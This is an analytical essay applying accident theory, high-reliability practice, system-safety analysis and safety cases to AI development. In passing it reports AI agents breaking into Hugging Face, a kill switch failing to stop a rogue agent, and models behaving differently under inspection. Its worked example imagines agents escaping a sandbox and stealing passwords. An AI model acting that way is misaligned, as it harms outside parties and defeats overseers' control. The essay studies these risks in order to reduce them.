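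The shuttle's two booster rockets were built in segments, and a pair of rubber O-rings sealed each joint. The design assumed that hot gas would never damage the rings. After the second shuttle flight, in November 1981, engineers found that gas had eroded one. They ran tests, calculated that a ring could lose much more rubber and still seal, noted that a second ring stood behind the first, and judged the risk acceptable. When later flights came back with more erosion, it was within the range they had come to expect. In 1985 they found a joint where gas had burned through the first ring and damaged the second. NASA formally restricted launches until the problem was solved, then waived the restriction for each flight that followed.

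Vaughan called this pattern the normalization of deviance, in which people gradually come to accept warning signs as ordinary because nothing bad has happened yet. This did not require anyone to break a rule. NASA's staff documented the damage, discussed it in the required reviews and signed the required forms.

On the evening of 27 January 1986, freezing weather was forecast for the next morning's launch. Engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, argued in a teleconference with NASA that cold would stiffen the rings. They recommended not launching below 53°F (12°C), the temperature of the coldest earlier flight. NASA's managers challenged the data, and one asked whether the company wanted him to wait until April. The Morton Thiokol staff left the call to confer. A senior executive told the head of engineering to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat, and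 the company then returned to the call and recommended launching.

NASA's procedures normally required a contractor to show that a flight was safe. One of the engineers testified that they had to prove that night that it was unsafe, and their evidence was not good enough for that. Their charts showed only flights with damaged rings, one of them in warm weather, so the damage did not appear to depend on temperature. Nobody on the call had compared these with the undamaged flights. The presidential commission later did, and found damage on three of the 20 launches at 66°F (19°C) or warmer and on all four at 63°F (17°C) or colder.

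Vaughan used the term structural secrecy for how an organisation's division of labour and layers of management keep information from people who need it, without anyone meaning to hide it. The officials who made the final decision to launch never heard about the teleconference, and Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after lift-off.

Perrow did not regard Challenger as a normal accident. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) reports that in the 1999 edition of his book he attributed it, along with the disasters at Bhopal and Chernobyl, to serious failures of management. The two accounts therefore support different remedies. If the danger comes from the connections between parts, engineers should loosen them or give up the technology, but if it comes from how an organisation interprets warnings, it might help to let someone who isn't responsible for the production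 schedule stop a launch.

### AI systems as candidates for normal accidents

In *Regulating for ‘normal AI accidents’* (2018), the legal scholar Maas argued that many AI systems are both complex and tightly coupled, the combination Perrow considered dangerous. Maas thought they might be even more prone to normal accidents than nuclear power or aviation. Their opacity makes them complex in Perrow's sense, because it may be unclear whether a sensor, the training data or an attacker caused a failure. They are often tightly coupled because they act so fast on networks, markets or battlefields that a person watching may be unable to step in before the damage spreads.

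He also expected some safety features to backfire. Software that monitors an AI system or shuts it down is another component that can fail unnoticed. People may trust an automated system too much to question it, as in 2003, when American crews in Iraq let Patriot missile batteries shoot down friendly aircraft. Opacity also makes it harder to learn from near misses, because operators may not recognise one.

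Maas allowed for exceptions, such as a court that uses an algorithm to advise on sentences. The advice may be biased, but judges work slowly enough for somebody to notice. The distinction between loosely and tightly coupled systems is more useful now than when Maas wrote, before chatbots were widely used. A chatbot is loosely coupled as long as a person reads its answers before acting on them. An agent has much less slack, and a group of agents that pass work to one another has even less.

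There is already some evidence of complex interactions in AI. OpenAI's sycophantic update combined changes that had each looked beneficial alone. Hendrycks and colleagues recall an earlier OpenAI experiment in which researchers tidying their code accidentally reversed the sign of the reward, and a model they were training to write pleasant text produced obscenities overnight. *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026) describes a classification of 1,642 recorded runs by groups of agents in seven software frameworks. Some runs failed because of poor design or inadequate checking of results, and others because the agents worked at cross purposes.

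Most of these were failed tasks, and OpenAI's researchers corrected their code the next day. They are evidence of the complexity that Perrow described, but not of tight coupling or disaster. *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (2025) warns that this could change, because errors may spread faster among agents that are closely linked and very similar. Similar agents may also fail from a shared cause. If a company has one copy of a model check another's work, an input that misleads the first may well mislead the second, so the check is much less reliable than it appears. Maas recommended a variety of designs for this sort of reason, along with limits on speed and autonomy, though he called his remedies largely speculative.

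### Normalization of deviance at AI companies

Vaughan's account is a reason to examine the companies developing AI. *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (Barkett, Graham and colleagues, 2026) compares frontier developers with the organisations behind Challenger, Three Mile Island and the Boeing 737 MAX. It looks for four mechanisms, and the evidence is much better for some than for others.

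The first mechanism is production pressure, which makes safety work look like an obstacle. AI companies clearly compete fiercely, and the American and Chinese governments treat AI as a matter of national power. Barkett and colleagues also claim that people arguing for caution now carry the burden of proof, as Thiokol's engineers did. They support this mainly with general writing about technological races and describe no release decision comparable to the teleconference. Anthropic went against this pressure when it withheld Claude Mythos Preview from general sale.

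Past success can give AI developers false assurance, as it did when space shuttles came home safely with damaged O-rings. Developers test each model on standard benchmarks and release it, and if nothing terrible happens, people become more confident in both the model and the tests. Yet models with good scores have later behaved in ways the benchmarks were not designed to detect. Barkett and colleagues cite the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents as a recent case. Such cases show that the tests have gaps, but a developer could know about the gaps and still have no better test.

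The evidence offered for structural secrecy is the separation between safety teams, product teams and executives, along with public complaints from safety researchers who left frontier developers and said that products came first. These researchers know things outsiders don't, but they were also unhappy enough to leave, and colleagues who thought their own warnings had been heard had less reason to speak publicly.

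The remaining mechanism is the erosion of independent oversight. Developers write their own safety policies, carry out most of the tests and decide whether they have complied, and much of the expertise needed to check them is inside the same companies. This is the best supported of the four claims, because the companies publish these arrangements. "Erosion" is an odd word for it, though, since AI never had an established regulator to weaken, and Barkett and colleagues themselves describe its governance as embryonic. In a young industry there may be no accepted standard to drift from, and whatever the companies currently do becomes the standard.

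Barkett and colleagues acknowledge that they have no "smoking gun". When a company rewrites its safety policy, it may be lowering its standards to keep up with a competitor, or it may have learned that the old policy was badly designed. They propose telling these apart by checking whether revisions follow new safety findings or rivals' product launches, but they have not carried out that study. They also accept that people in AI discuss these dangers far more openly than NASA or Boeing did, but argue that awareness won't help much while the incentives stay the same.

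### Whether the theory can be wrong

Critics complain that no observation could refute Perrow's theory. This is fair to the claim that accidents are inevitable, because it sets no date. An accident at a plant confirms the claim, and a plant that has run safely for 40 years may still have one later. But Perrow's account also implies comparisons that could turn out false. Complex and tightly coupled systems should have more accidents of this kind than simple or loosely coupled ones, and loosening a system should reduce them. Perrow thought something like this had happened in air traffic control, where better organisation and equipment had reduced both complexity and tight coupling.

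Such comparisons require researchers to agree on where each system belongs, but Perrow placed systems by judgement, with no instrument for measuring complexity or coupling. *Perrow's `System Accidents'*, a commentary that uses an aviation case, observes that an interface between two parts is itself a part. An analyst can therefore describe the same event as an unforeseen interaction or as the failure of one badly designed component. Maas lists Challenger among the disasters that people have explained with normal accident theory, although Perrow excluded it. Perrow (2011) later applied the theory to the meltdowns at Fukushima, where regulators had failed and the plant's owner had ignored warnings about tsunamis. Supporters can reply that rough categories are still useful, as doctors found with "mild" and "severe" long before they had blood tests. Such categories can separate clear cases such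 as a reactor and a post office, but they don't settle where a company's customer-service agents belong.

Cases chosen because they ended in disaster can't show how often disaster happens. Barkett and colleagues accept this about their three examples. They cite a review of 33 studies that found normalization of deviance in every industry it covered, but those were studies of normalization, so the finding is unsurprising. Many organisations may have tolerated small deviations for decades without an accident, and their cases are less likely to be written about.

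Nuclear power is one of the few fields where the rate of major accidents can be roughly estimated. Commercial reactors have run for about 20,000 reactor-years, with three major accidents (Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima). That is one for every 6,700 years that a single reactor operates, or one every 15 years across the world's 440 or so reactors. So Perrow could be right that such accidents will keep happening, even though an individual plant manager could reasonably expect never to see one.

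No one can make the same calculation for AI, because developers do not routinely publish how long their agents run or how many failures they catch. Even with a count of failures, people would need to know how many could become catastrophes. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, point out that evidence of an initial failure is not evidence that it will spread, defeat every attempt to stop it and leave no way to recover. Perrow's theory gives a reason to expect serious accidents where companies connect opaque systems closely and run them fast. Companies choose how closely to connect them, and could leave more slack if they accepted some loss of speed and convenience.

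## The view that disciplined organisations can run them safely

Perrow believed that no organisation could both hold operators to strict central orders and leave them free to use their own judgement. In the 1980s a group at the University of California, Berkeley, began studying organisations that seemed to do both. The political scientist Todd La Porte, the psychologist Karlene Roberts, the physicist turned organisational researcher Gene Rochlin and their colleagues spent long periods aboard American aircraft carriers, in air traffic control centres and at the Diablo Canyon nuclear plant in California. They called these high-reliability organisations, meaning ones that run a hazardous technology for long periods with very few serious accidents.

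People who apply this work to AI accept that models will surprise their developers. They think a disciplined developer could catch most surprises early and correct them. Some also think no AI company is disciplined enough yet.

### How authority moves when work speeds up

An aircraft carrier's crew launches and lands jets about a minute apart, on a deck crowded with fuel, bombs and people, many of them around 20 years old and new to the ship. The ship is formally a strict hierarchy, but in *The Self-Designing High-Reliability Organization* (1987), Rochlin, La Porte and Roberts reported that the most junior sailor on deck has the authority and the duty to halt flight operations without asking anyone. Officers may review the decision afterwards, but they don't punish a sailor for stopping the jets by mistake.

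La Porte and Paula Consolini, in *Working in Practice but Not in Theory* (1991), described how the same crew worked differently as conditions changed. In quiet periods people followed rank and written procedure. When the tempo rose, authority moved to whoever knew most about the immediate problem, so a senior officer might take directions from a junior one. In an emergency, such as a fire on deck, everyone switched to drilled roles assigned in advance. When an air traffic controller's screen filled with aircraft, colleagues gathered round without waiting for an order, watched for conflicts the controller might miss, and left when the traffic thinned. At Diablo Canyon, where the pace was slower, staff relied on written procedures that they kept revising as they found cases the procedures didn't fit.

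This arrangement answers Perrow's objection, but it is expensive because the crews trained constantly and the organisations kept more people and equipment than they needed on an ordinary day.

The Berkeley group chose organisations with good safety records, so its work has the opposite weakness to Perrow's study of disasters. Without a comparison group, nobody can tell which of the organisations' habits made them safe. Such habits also took many years and many accidents to develop. The US Navy and Marine Corps lost 776 aircraft in accidents in 1954, and they reduced losses to a few dozen a year only after decades of changes to ships, training and procedures.

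### Five principles for managing the unexpected

Karl Weick and Kathleen Sutcliffe, who study organisations, turned such observations into five principles in *Managing the Unexpected* (2001). The first is preoccupation with failure, which means treating a small lapse as a sign that something larger may be wrong. When a sailor on the carrier Carl Vinson reported losing a tool on deck, where a jet engine could have sucked it in, commanders sent the aircraft already in the air to bases on land until the crew found the tool. The next day they commended the sailor at a ceremony.

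Reluctance to simplify means resisting the first convenient explanation. At a nuclear plant, this can mean that operators, maintenance staff and engineers each have to examine a puzzling reading before anyone declares it harmless. Sensitivity to operations means knowing what is happening now. Aircraft carrier crews do this by talking over several channels at once and repeating information that others should already have.

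A commitment to resilience means preparing to recover from errors that nobody prevented. Navy pilots push their engines to full power as they touch down on a carrier, so that they can take off again if the aircraft's hook misses the arresting wires. Deference to expertise means giving a decision to the person best placed to make it. A landing signal officer beside the deck can order an approaching pilot of any rank to abandon the landing.

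Hospitals have since tried to import some of these practices, with mixed results. In 2009 a study of eight hospitals in eight cities reported that the death rate after surgery fell from 1.5 to 0.8 per cent when teams adopted a checklist modelled partly on aviation's. Ontario then required its hospitals to use surgical checklists. A 2014 study of 101 of them found that the death rate had gone from 0.71 to 0.65 per cent, a difference that could be due to chance, although nearly all the hospitals reported using the checklist. One explanation is that teams in the first study had volunteered and changed how they worked together, while many in Ontario only filled in the form.

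### SUBSAFE

The US Navy's submarine safety programme, SUBSAFE, has a longer record and a clearer contrast between the periods before and after it began. The nuclear submarine Thresher sank during a test dive on 10 April 1963, killing all 129 people aboard. Investigators concluded that a pipe joint had probably failed and let seawater into the engine room. The reactor shut down, and the crew could not empty the ballast tanks fast enough to surface. Before the voyage, a shipyard had tested 145 of the vessel's roughly 3,000 joints of this type and found about 14 per cent substandard. If the untested joints were similar, about 400 of them were substandard when the vessel sailed.

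SUBSAFE, which the Navy set up that year, aims to keep water out of the hull and to let a submarine recover if water gets in. For every part that matters to either aim, the builder has to produce records of measurements, tests or observations that somebody else can check, which the Navy calls objective quality evidence. The records cover the part's design, material, manufacture and testing. The Navy won't certify the submarine for unrestricted diving without them, however confident the engineers are. When a shipyard later opens a certified system for repair, it has to document the work and certify the system again.

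The programme also separates three jobs. A manager is responsible for cost and schedule, a technical authority sets the requirements, and a safety office checks compliance. A manager who is running late can choose only among options the technical authority has approved, a protection Challenger's engineers lacked. Staff attend yearly training that covers the loss of the Thresher, so that a long run of safe voyages doesn't lead them to think the rules are unnecessary.

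Rear Admiral Paul Sullivan told a congressional committee in 2003 that the Navy had lost 16 submarines outside combat between 1915 and 1963, or one every three years. Since then it has lost one at sea, the Scorpion, which sank in 1968 with 99 men aboard. The Scorpion was not SUBSAFE-certified, and no certified submarine has sunk at sea.

The comparison slightly overstates the programme's effect, because the earlier total includes primitive boats and wartime accidents. Between the end of the Second World War and 1963 the Navy lost three submarines (Cochino, Stickleback and Thresher), or one every six years. At that rate it would have lost about ten more by now. Better designs must account for some of the difference but can't easily account for all of it, since the Soviet and Russian navies lost at least four nuclear submarines at sea over the same decades.

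SUBSAFE's narrow scope is probably part of why it works. It did not stop the crew of the San Francisco from hitting an undersea mountain in 2005, though the damaged submarine surfaced and all but one of the crew survived. It also did not stop an arsonist from wrecking the Miami in a shipyard in 2012. Inspectors can check joint by joint that water stays out of the hull. An AI developer who wanted to copy the programme would need an equally definite property, such as "no model in training can reach the internet", rather than "the model is safe".

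### System safety, and an analysis of a training run

Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology who has studied SUBSAFE, developed a general method for finding such properties. Her approach, system safety, treats accidents as failures of control over a whole system, including its people and managers, so an accident can happen even when every part does its job. *Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an American healthcare algorithm that chose patients for extra care by predicting how much their treatment would cost. Black patients spent less than white patients with equivalent conditions, so the algorithm underestimated their needs. Its developers had worried about bias but did not see that the cost figures would introduce it.

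Leveson's method of analysis is called System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA). Suppose a developer applied it to the decision to stop or continue a training run in which thousands of copies of a model practise computer tasks and the training software rewards success.

The analysts first list the losses they want to avoid. In this case, the list might include damage to other people's computers, the escape of a copy of the model from the company's control, and the waste of weeks of expensive computing. Wasted computing is included because otherwise the answer would always be to stop.

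They then identify hazards, which are states of the system that lead to a loss if conditions are bad enough. One hazard is that the model can reach computers outside its sandbox, the sealed environment where it is meant to work. Another is that training continues while nobody knows whether the model is still inside. They turn each hazard into a requirement. For example, the run must stop before an escaped agent can do damage.

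Next they draw the control structure, a map of who can command what and how those giving commands learn the result. Senior managers approve the run, a research lead directs it, an engineer on duty can pause it, and software starts and stops the agents. Information comes back from the agents' logs to automated monitors, then to the engineer as alerts, and finally to the managers as reports.

For each command on the map, the analysts ask how it could be unsafe. Leveson distinguishes four ways, and the table shows each one for the engineer's command to pause.

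| Kind of unsafe control action | Example |
|---|---|
| Nobody gives the command when the system needs it | The engineer dismisses an alert while an agent is breaking into another company's server |
| Giving the command creates a hazard | The engineer shuts down the whole cluster, monitors included, while a program that an agent started elsewhere keeps running |
| The command comes too early, too late or in the wrong order | The engineer pauses the run after an agent has already sent out a stolen password |
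| The command ends too soon or lasts too long | A manager lifts the pause before anyone has closed the gap in the sandbox |

Finally, they look for causes. The engineer might dismiss a real alert because the last 50 were false, because the company's diagrams wrongly show that the sandbox has no route out, or because pausing requires permission from someone with a launch date to meet. The engineer might also give the right command and find that it doesn't work. Tom's Hardware's *Former OpenAI safety employee says company’s safety culture is broken* mentions a recent incident in which a "kill switch" failed to stop a rogue agent. If a training dashboard showed only that someone had sent the stop command, and not whether the agents had stopped, it could mislead people as the panel light at Three Mile Island did.

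According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026), OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of a concern surfacing. For likely breaches of critical security boundaries, staff are then expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is false. This puts the burden of proof on the people who want to continue, as Challenger's engineers wanted. The process may still be slow. If both steps took the full 30 minutes, an agent acting once every ten seconds would take 360 actions before the pause. An analyst would probably ask for software that suspends the agent before people investigate.

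The method suits unpredictable systems surprisingly well, because analysts don't have to predict which new ability will let a model escape its sandbox. They only have to treat a model outside its sandbox as a hazard. But someone has to think of the hazard, and the people in control need accurate information. Some models may recognise an inspection and behave differently while it lasts, which a faulty pressure gauge can't do.

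### Safety frameworks and safety cases

AI companies have borrowed two devices from this tradition. One is the frontier safety framework, a developer's written policy that ties specific safeguards to levels of model capability. Such policies are also called if-then commitments, because if a model can do a certain dangerous thing, the company must have certain protections in place before going further. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, traces the first of these policies to September 2023. Sixteen companies promised in May 2024 to write one, and four more joined later. By December 2025, twelve companies had published theirs.

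In *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI tracks biological and chemical, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement capabilities, and sets two thresholds for them. A model reaches "High" if it could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and OpenAI then requires adequate safeguards before release. It reaches "Critical" if it could open unprecedented routes to severe harm, and OpenAI then requires safeguards during development too. The appeal of this approach is that a company can agree on precautions before it knows when it will need them, and before it has a finished product it wants to sell.

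The commitment covers only listed dangers. OpenAI tracks a capability only if the risk is, among other things, plausible and measurable. In 2025 it placed long-range autonomy and the undermining of safeguards in a separate research category, because it was still working out how these could cause harm and how to test for them. An unexpected capability may fit neither category.

A safety case puts more of the burden of proof on the developer. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines safety cases as structured, defensible arguments that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Britain made them compulsory for offshore oil and gas installations after the Piper Alpha platform exploded in 1988, killing 167 people. The operator states a claim, divides it into smaller claims and supplies evidence for each. For a training run, the main claim might be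 that no agent can damage outside computers. The developer would have to show that the sandbox has no connection to the internet, that determined attempts to break out have failed, and that monitors would catch an escape in time to stop it. A reviewer can reject the case if the evidence for any of these is weak, without proving that the run is dangerous.

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring developers to write structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, the reward-based method in the example above. Ideally this documentation would amount to a safety case, a standard OpenAI called an "aspirational north star". OpenAI acknowledged that the rigour of aviation or nuclear power is hard to match because each new level of capability adds complexity.

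卜's *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则* describes the proposed procedure. Someone outside the team that wrote the case looks for holes in it and writes a dissent report with a separate estimate of the risk, and the training team has to respond. The case then goes to senior leaders, including the chief scientist and the head of safety, any one of whom can veto the run. Training pauses automatically if nobody acknowledges a priority alert in time. If staff discover a flaw that undermines the case, they begin pausing every run that depends on it. These rules resemble the sailor's authority to halt flights and SUBSAFE's separation of jobs, except that the people with vetoes are executives of a company that also wants to release the model.

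OpenAI was still putting the guidelines into practice when it published them. *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) states that by November the company had introduced safety cases and required a safety review before a model moved from research to internal use, and again before public release. OpenAI also recommended training frontier models without live internet access, and described teams of its strongest models continually trying to break out of the sandbox. A reviewer can check whether a company has taken these specific steps.

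A safety case can still become a formality. In 2006 a British Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people aboard, although it had a safety case. The official inquiry found that the people who prepared the safety case had assumed from the start that the aircraft was safe and had left many hazards unresolved. A dissent report is a sensible precaution against this, provided the dissenter has enough time and knowledge to find what they missed.

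### What a frontier developer lacks

The organisations that the Berkeley group studied were disciplined, but their technology was also fairly stable, so a lesson from one year still applied the next. A frontier developer replaces its models within months. In *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, Navaie (2026) argues that aviation's numerical targets don't carry over to AI because the technology changes so quickly, and because AI lacks both data on how often serious failures happen and a clear account of the forms they take.

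Aviation's design target is less than one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours. Demonstrating this with 95 per cent confidence through test flights alone would take about three billion hours without a failure, or 1,000 aircraft flying day and night for some 340 years. Engineers instead calculate the figure from the known failure rates of an aircraft's parts. A neural network has no such parts, so a developer who offered a similar number would mostly be guessing.

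Defenders can reply that AI developers, unlike carrier crews, can gain experience by putting a model in the same situation 10,000 times, then changing one detail and running it again, without endangering a pilot. They can also keep a complete record of what the model did. This helps with failures that show up in simulation, but less with models that recognise tests. Navaie points out that engineers in other hazardous industries seldom face this difficulty.

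Developers know some of the hazards but are still discovering others. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that a model built for long tasks failed in ways the company's existing tests did not capture, even during limited use by its own staff. OpenAI paused access, built new tests from the failures, added monitoring of the model's whole course of action, and then restored limited access. The company regards this as support for iterative deployment, its practice of releasing systems in stages and learning from what goes wrong. The episode meets the standard of a rare and correctable failure, if only because few people had access to the model.

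La Porte and Consolini thought that high-reliability organisations could not depend on learning by trial and error, because the next error might leave no chance to try again. David Robinson helped draft OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and oversaw safety reports for 12 model launches. He left the company and made much the same objection in October 2026. The Indian Express' *OpenAI safety employee quits, says ‘time for trial and error is over’* reports that he called for safeguards closer to those in nuclear power and aviation. OpenAI responded that it pauses training or holds models back when it needs to slow down. Robinson's complaint is compatible with the Berkeley research, because he thinks that careful organisations could do better and that OpenAI is not one of them.

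Freedom from commercial pressure is the hardest condition to reproduce. The Navy doesn't lose customers when it keeps a submarine in port. A profit motive doesn't rule out high reliability, since the Diablo Canyon nuclear plant belongs to an investor-owned utility, Pacific Gas and Electric. But in 2018 a power line that the company had neglected started the Camp Fire, which killed 85 people, and the company pleaded guilty to 84 counts of involuntary manslaughter. The nuclear plant had resident federal inspectors and a regulator that could close it. Its reliability seems to have depended on how people ran and supervised it, and did not spread to the rest of the firm.

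DT Next's *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn’t Doing Enough About Security* reports that two OpenAI employees warned executives about poor monitoring of tests months before the break-in at Hugging Face, and that the executives told them the tests had to proceed quickly so that the models could come out on time. According to Help Net Security, OpenAI has since expanded its monitoring, even though it estimates that this adds 20 per cent to the computing needed to run the monitored models.

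A company that pays such costs alone may fall behind its rivals, so defenders of this view want every company to pay them. News' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) reports that in November 2026 OpenAI proposed capability thresholds for the whole industry. Developers would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before crossing each one, starting with the ability to monitor a model reliably. Similarly, after Three Mile Island, nuclear companies founded an institute to inspect one another's plants, knowing that another accident anywhere could close them all. But they already had a government regulator that could shut a plant down. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) notes that OpenAI left open how anyone would enforce its thresholds and what role governments might have.

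## The view that AI can be governed as bureaucracies and markets are

Governments already enforce rules on banks, stock exchanges and their own departments, although no official can follow everything that happens inside them. Some scholars conclude that AI is a less novel problem than it looks. People found ways to audit markets and bureaucracies, correct them and limit their powers without learning to predict them.

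### Systems that work from narrow inputs

Former US Navy Secretary Richard Danzig, in *Machines, Bureaucracies, and Markets as Artificial Intelligences* (2022), treats all three as inventions for handling more information than one mind can. A market takes in offers to buy and sell, a bureaucracy takes in boxes ticked on forms, and a machine-learning system takes in digits. Each finds patterns in its inputs without understanding the circumstances behind them, which makes it fast but unable to account for anything the inputs leave out.

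Australia's "Robodebt" scheme shows how badly this can go without any AI. From 2016 the government's welfare service took claimants' yearly income from tax records, spread it evenly over 26 fortnights and compared each fortnight's average with the income they had reported. Someone who earned A$26,000 in the first half of the year and claimed benefits in the second appeared to have earned A$1,000 every fortnight, including those for which they had truthfully reported no income. The service demanded money back unless they could produce old payslips.

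Danzig also points out that people live with markets and bureaucracies whose results they can't predict. Nobody can reliably forecast share prices, and if somebody could, there would be little need for a market to set them. Applicants for a visa or a security clearance often don't know why officials refused them. Societies kept both institutions and regulated them, usually after a disaster. The United States created the Securities and Exchange Commission after the crash of 1929 and tightened its banking rules after the financial crisis of 2008. Danzig expects AI to follow the same course.

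The comparison has a weakness here, because an AI agent may take a kind of action that nobody anticipated. Nobody can predict the numbers a stock exchange produces, but they are always prices and quantities, so regulators can prepare a response in advance. American exchanges, for example, halt trading for 15 minutes when the main share index falls 7 per cent in a day. Danzig could answer that markets also produce unforeseen kinds of events, since few regulators before 2008 expected American home loans to bring down banks in Europe. But in that case, the regulation came only after millions of people had lost their jobs.

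### Who needs to understand the system

Danzig thinks it is a mistake to demand that AI be transparent to everyone. How much opacity matters depends on a person's relation to the system, and he distinguishes subjects, users, partners and overseers. Suppose a benefits agency uses an AI agent to handle disability claims. The agent reads the form and the medical records, writes to doctors for missing evidence, and recommends a decision.

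Danzig believes that people subject to a system, as the claimants are here, resent its failure to understand them more than their own failure to understand it. Callers feel this resentment when their problem isn't on the telephone menu. He would therefore put more effort into making AI responsive to unusual circumstances than into making it explain itself, though greater responsiveness would require the agency to collect more private information.

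Users employ a system for a standard purpose and can ignore how it works, as most drivers ignore the gearbox. A clerk who has the agent translate a letter is a user. A case officer who weighs the agent's recommendation against what she saw on a home visit is a partner, and she needs to know how often the agent is wrong and what it leaves out. Danzig would train and certify partners more thoroughly than users, as pilots need more training than drivers.

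Opacity is most harmful to overseers, the people who design, audit and regulate the system. Danzig says that users need to trust the system while overseers need to distrust it, and that even overseers can't eliminate opacity. Experts can read every line of ordinary software and still miss security flaws.

He may underrate what the people affected by decisions need. A claimant who doesn't know why the agency refused her can't easily appeal, and appeals are one way overseers find out that something has gone wrong.

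### Treating a model as a junior official

Organisations usually test a machine before it enters service and afterwards check it mainly for wear. But they train and examine a junior official, then continue with probation, supervision and regular audits, and they widen the official's duties, narrow them or dismiss the official depending on how well the official works. Danzig proposes governing AI in this second way, because a single test can't justify permanent approval of a model that changes or meets situations its testers never imagined.

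At the benefits agency, the agent might begin by drafting decisions that nobody acts on, while case officers decide the same claims without seeing the drafts. If the drafts proved sound, the agency could let the agent approve simple claims and send every likely refusal to a person. Auditors would keep re-examining a sample of decisions, and if they found too many mistakes, the agency would withdraw the agent's power to approve claims.

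An official's record helps predict their future conduct partly because the same person stays in the job. An AI supplier may replace its model within months, and OpenAI's sycophantic update of April 2025 showed how much one revision can change behaviour. The agency would have to put each new version on probation, though it could shorten the probation by testing the model on thousands of old claims overnight.

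### Technologies that compress what people know

*Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* (Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues, 2025) places large models in a family that includes writing, print, markets and bureaucracies. All of these let people use information that others have gathered, but lose some of it when they compress it. Markets compress information into prices. The economist Friedrich Hayek observed that a manufacturer who uses tin needs to know only that the price has gone up, not whether a mine has closed or somebody has found a new use for the metal. But the price may leave out the pollution from the smelter.

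A language model compresses text. Someone who asks a chatbot for a job application letter draws on letters by thousands of earlier applicants, and on the judgement of the workers who rated the model's answers. Because developers train models to do well on average, the models tend to be least accurate in situations that were rare in or missing from the training data.

The detail lost in simplifying things can matter more to some people than to others. In a 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Henry Farrell and Cosma Shalizi give the example of the grain trade in nineteenth-century Chicago. Merchants sorted wheat into a few grades so that buyers didn't have to inspect it. Grain elevator owners then mixed just enough good wheat into poor wheat to raise the whole lot to a higher grade. Farmers felt robbed, but they struggled to explain how such a technical scheme cheated them.

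Farrell and Shalizi expect AI in government to cause disputes of this sort, and they reject the idea that it will make bureaucracies perfectly obedient. Chinese leaders, for instance, have promoted provincial officials partly on economic growth, and the officials learned to inflate the figures. If the leaders turn to AI-written assessments instead, officials can learn to write documents that an AI will summarise favourably. An algorithm also cannot settle what an agency is for. In the 1930s the Work Projects Administration, an American job-creation agency, had to choose between helping the unemployed immediately and stimulating the economy, and no calculation could determine how much of one goal was worth giving up for the other.

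This account gives only qualified support to the idea that institutions can govern AI. Farrell and colleagues list institutions that softened the effects of earlier technologies, such as libel law for print and deposit insurance for banks. They add that these worked unevenly, needed constant revision, and existed only because people campaigned for them. Farrell's *Understanding AI as a social technology* also stresses that markets and bureaucracies can still crush people who get in their way, so an institution can do serious harm even if it is governable.

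### Controlling an organisation that knows more than its overseers

Economists and political scientists use the principal-agent problem to explain why delegation goes wrong. A principal, such as a minister, gives a task to an agent, such as an official, who knows more about it and may want something different. ("Agent" here means anyone who acts for another, human or not.) Before the appointment, the minister can't easily tell whether a candidate is good or just interviews well. Afterwards, she can't see how much care the official takes.

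She can screen applicants, monitor the work, and attach rewards and penalties to what she finds. In the simplest version of the theory, an official who cares only about personal gain will do the job properly if

p × L > g,

where g is what the official gains by cutting a corner, p is the chance of being caught, and L is the loss if caught. Suppose approving a claim without reading the file saves an hour, worth £20 to the official. If the penalty is dismissal from a job that is worth £50,000 to him, the agency needs to catch only 1 such case in 2,500. If the penalty is a £100 fine, it has to catch 1 in 5. Severe penalties let a minister get by with little monitoring.

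The benefits agency's AI has no salary or career, so it isn't clear what L would be. The agency can put the penalty on the supplier instead, for example by charging it for every wrong decision that auditors find. The supplier then has a reason to improve the model, but it knows much more about the model than the agency does, so the agency now has the same problem with the supplier that it had with the AI. And if the agency pays for each claim closed, it is likely to get a model that closes claims quickly, whether or not the decisions are right.

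Monitoring can take two forms, which the political scientists Mathew McCubbins and Thomas Schwartz named in 1984. In a "police patrol", overseers look for trouble themselves by inspecting a sample of an organisation's work. With a "fire alarm", they give other people the information and the right to complain, and investigate when somebody does. McCubbins and Schwartz argued that the US Congress sensibly preferred alarms, which took less effort and often revealed problems that a patrol would have missed. They were answering critics who thought Congress neglected its duty to supervise government agencies.

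Suppose the benefits agency decides 500,000 claims a year and its auditors re-examine 2,000 at random. A fault makes the AI reject everyone with a rare disease that affects 1 claimant in 10,000, or 50 people. The audit has about an 18 per cent chance (1 − 0.9999²⁰⁰⁰) of including at least one of them. A patients' charity might hear from several of them within weeks. But claimants who receive too much money have little reason to complain, so the agency needs patrols such as this audit to find overpayments.

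A warning also helps only if someone acts on it. In March 2017 a member of an Australian tribunal ruled that a Robodebt demand had no legal basis. The government did not appeal, the ruling stayed unpublished, and the scheme ran until November 2019. The government later agreed to refund A$721 million.

How well any of this works depends on what overseers can observe. In *Bureaucracy* (1989), the political scientist James Q. Wilson sorted government agencies by whether managers can observe their staff's work and whether they can observe its results. The table gives his name for each type, one kind of agency that fits it, and a task that a benefits agency might give an AI.

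| | Managers can observe the results | Managers can't readily observe the results |
|---|---|---|
| Managers can observe the work | Production: tax collection. AI task: calculating a pension from a record of contributions | Procedural: workplace safety inspection. AI task: deciding whether somebody is too ill to work |
| Managers can't readily observe the work | Craft: an army at war. AI task: picking out suspected fraud for investigators to check | Coping: schools, police patrols. AI task: advising distressed claimants in private conversations |

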